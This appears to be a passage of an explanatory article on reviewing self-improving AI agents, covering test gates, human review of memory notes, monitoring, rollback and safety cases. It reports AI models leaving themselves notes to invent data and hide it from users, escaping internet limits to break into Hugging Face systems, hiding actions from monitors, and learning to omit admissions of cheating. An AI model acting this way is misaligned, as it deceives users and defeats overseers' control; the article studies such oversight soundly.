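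Most of the gates in the table measure only task success. Yang and colleagues warn that passing ENGRAM's test doesn't establish privacy protection, factual reliability or safety. The self-changed agents in SEABench completed more tasks but also failed more safety tests, so a gate that measured only task completion would have accepted them.

Reusing a test makes it less informative. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such changes passes. For instance, the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on Polyglot did worse on the full set of tasks than on the tasks used to choose it.

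Mistake Notebook Learning has a more basic problem. Its "accept-if-improves" gate tests each note on the same problems that the note came from. In math and database tasks, the model has also seen the correct answers when it writes the note. A note that repeated an answer would pass, so the gate protects less than its name suggests. Su and colleagues use separate test problems for their main math and database results, and scores rise for most of the models they tried, so the notes hold more than copied answers.

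Fan and colleagues handled this better in the weight-editing experiment, because they used their hidden practice problems only once per session. A developer who wants to keep that protection for hundreds of rounds needs a supply of new problems, which someone has to write or find.

### How far it helps that people can read notes

A person can sometimes see what is wrong with a note without running a test. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior by its models during training or testing. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Anyone who had read that note would have known to delete it. OpenAI said that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes. It also said the cases don't show how common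 such misbehavior is, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

Most bad notes are probably harder to recognize, because a lesson can sound sensible even when it comes from an attempt that failed or only appeared to succeed. Wu and colleagues cite research which found that much of what agents store comes from such attempts.

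A note can also misstate why an attempt worked. Suppose the invoice agent tries to log in, gets an error, tries again and succeeds. It may write "log in twice on this site", when the supplier's server was down for a minute. A reviewer who sees only the note can't tell that the explanation is wrong. She would need the record of the attempt, and ideally a few more attempts with and without the note.

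That kind of checking takes time. If an agent service handles 1,000 sessions a day and each produces two notes, spending one minute on each note takes about 33 hours, or a full working day for four people. Reading a random 5% takes less than two hours. If 60 of the day's notes contain the same mistake, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one note contains it, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore likely to find repeated mistakes but miss a single false lesson, which may be enough to do damage, as the refund in Shao's experiment suggests.

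It is hard to say how well reviewers do in practice. Anthropic lets customers review dreaming's changes, but its announcement has no figures on how many bad ones they catch. Researchers who train models on synthetic text read very little of it. The EntiGraph team checked 150 sentences, about one in every 120,000, assuming 25 tokens per sentence.

People can check more when they use software to search for a pattern they have already noticed. For example, Procedural Memory Distillation uses filters for test-taking shortcuts.

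OpenAI divides the work similarly when it monitors its agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff see only the likely serious violations that this software passes on, and they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

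### When deleting a note isn't enough

Once a developer has trained a lesson into the weights, deleting the note may change little. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, agents usually acted the same with or without a note they had already trained on. Yang and colleagues also point out that deleting a record from ENGRAM's archive doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

Restoring earlier weights is more reliable, if the developer has kept them. ENGRAM keeps the last approved version of each skill, so a failed update leaves the agent as it was. Fan and colleagues note that each of their edits is a short program that a person can read and undo "like a commit" (a recorded change to software). But the memory store may still contain notes written by the faulty version, so an operator may have to return it to the same date as the weights.

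A reviewer also learns much less from reading an edit to the weights than from reading a note. The reviewer can see from the code which setting the most successful edit raised, but not whether the model will still refuse a harmful request.

### What developers say should be required

Fan and colleagues say that developers should evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and that a person should confirm it before use. But their own experiment, as the Rio Times points out, measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. A person asked to approve the best edit would have seen a 6.6-point gain in math but no safety results.

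OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which could help an approver work out what evidence to ask for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. A safety case for the invoice agent might include the claim that the agent can't send money, with evidence that its account has no permission to make payments.

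That argument remains valid after the agent's weights change, unlike an argument based on good behavior in earlier tests, which would need new evidence every day if the model updated itself nightly. Limits on what an agent can reach are therefore especially useful for self-improving systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar approach. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

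OpenAI runs most of these checks itself, and its procedures have failed before. In July 2026, its models got around limits on internet access during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another case, OpenAI accidentally let the language models that graded some of its training runs read the trained model's private reasoning. A model that loses points for admitting that it cheated can learn to leave the admission out, and monitors that read its reasoning will then miss the cheating. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis of that mistake. Outside reviewers can check such an analysis only if the company shows them the evidence.

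### What review costs

The argument against these checks is that a fast loop loses much of its value if it has to wait for people. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that the stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to research. Anthropic promotes its outcomes feature partly by saying that agents can correct their own work "without a human needing to review each attempt."

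A small loop would slow down too. Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions took a few hours each on one chip. If a session takes four hours and a person needs 20 hours to evaluate and approve a new model, eight sessions that produce three edits take 92 hours instead of 32. (The gate saves some of the reviewer's time, because the model withdrew its edits in the other five sessions.)

How much this delay matters depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose review makes a loop three times slower, so it completes five rounds in the time that 15 would otherwise take, and the first round adds 6 points:

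| Each round's gain, relative to the one before | Total after 5 reviewed rounds | Total after 15 unreviewed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Equal | 30 | 90 |
| 1.2 times | 45 | 432 |

(The last row is possible only on a measure with no upper limit.) Stopping for review gives up less than half a point if gains halve each round and most of the benefit if they compound, though in that case an unnoticed fault could also grow over ten more rounds. The experiments so far look much more like the first row. With the stable recipe for web research, a developer could have stopped after the first round for a thorough review and given up little improvement.

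A developer can reduce the delay by letting the loop run in isolation and reviewing only the version it plans to deploy. That would satisfy a rule that a person must confirm each model before use, if "use" means deployment and not the next round of self-editing. But the reviewer would then see the combined result of many changes and be less likely to find the one that caused a problem.

People can also spend their time writing tests that a program can run. Early stopping in Shafayat's experiment needed true answers to only about 170 math problems. Writing those answers takes much less work than reading the model's 32 attempts at each of 17,000 problems.
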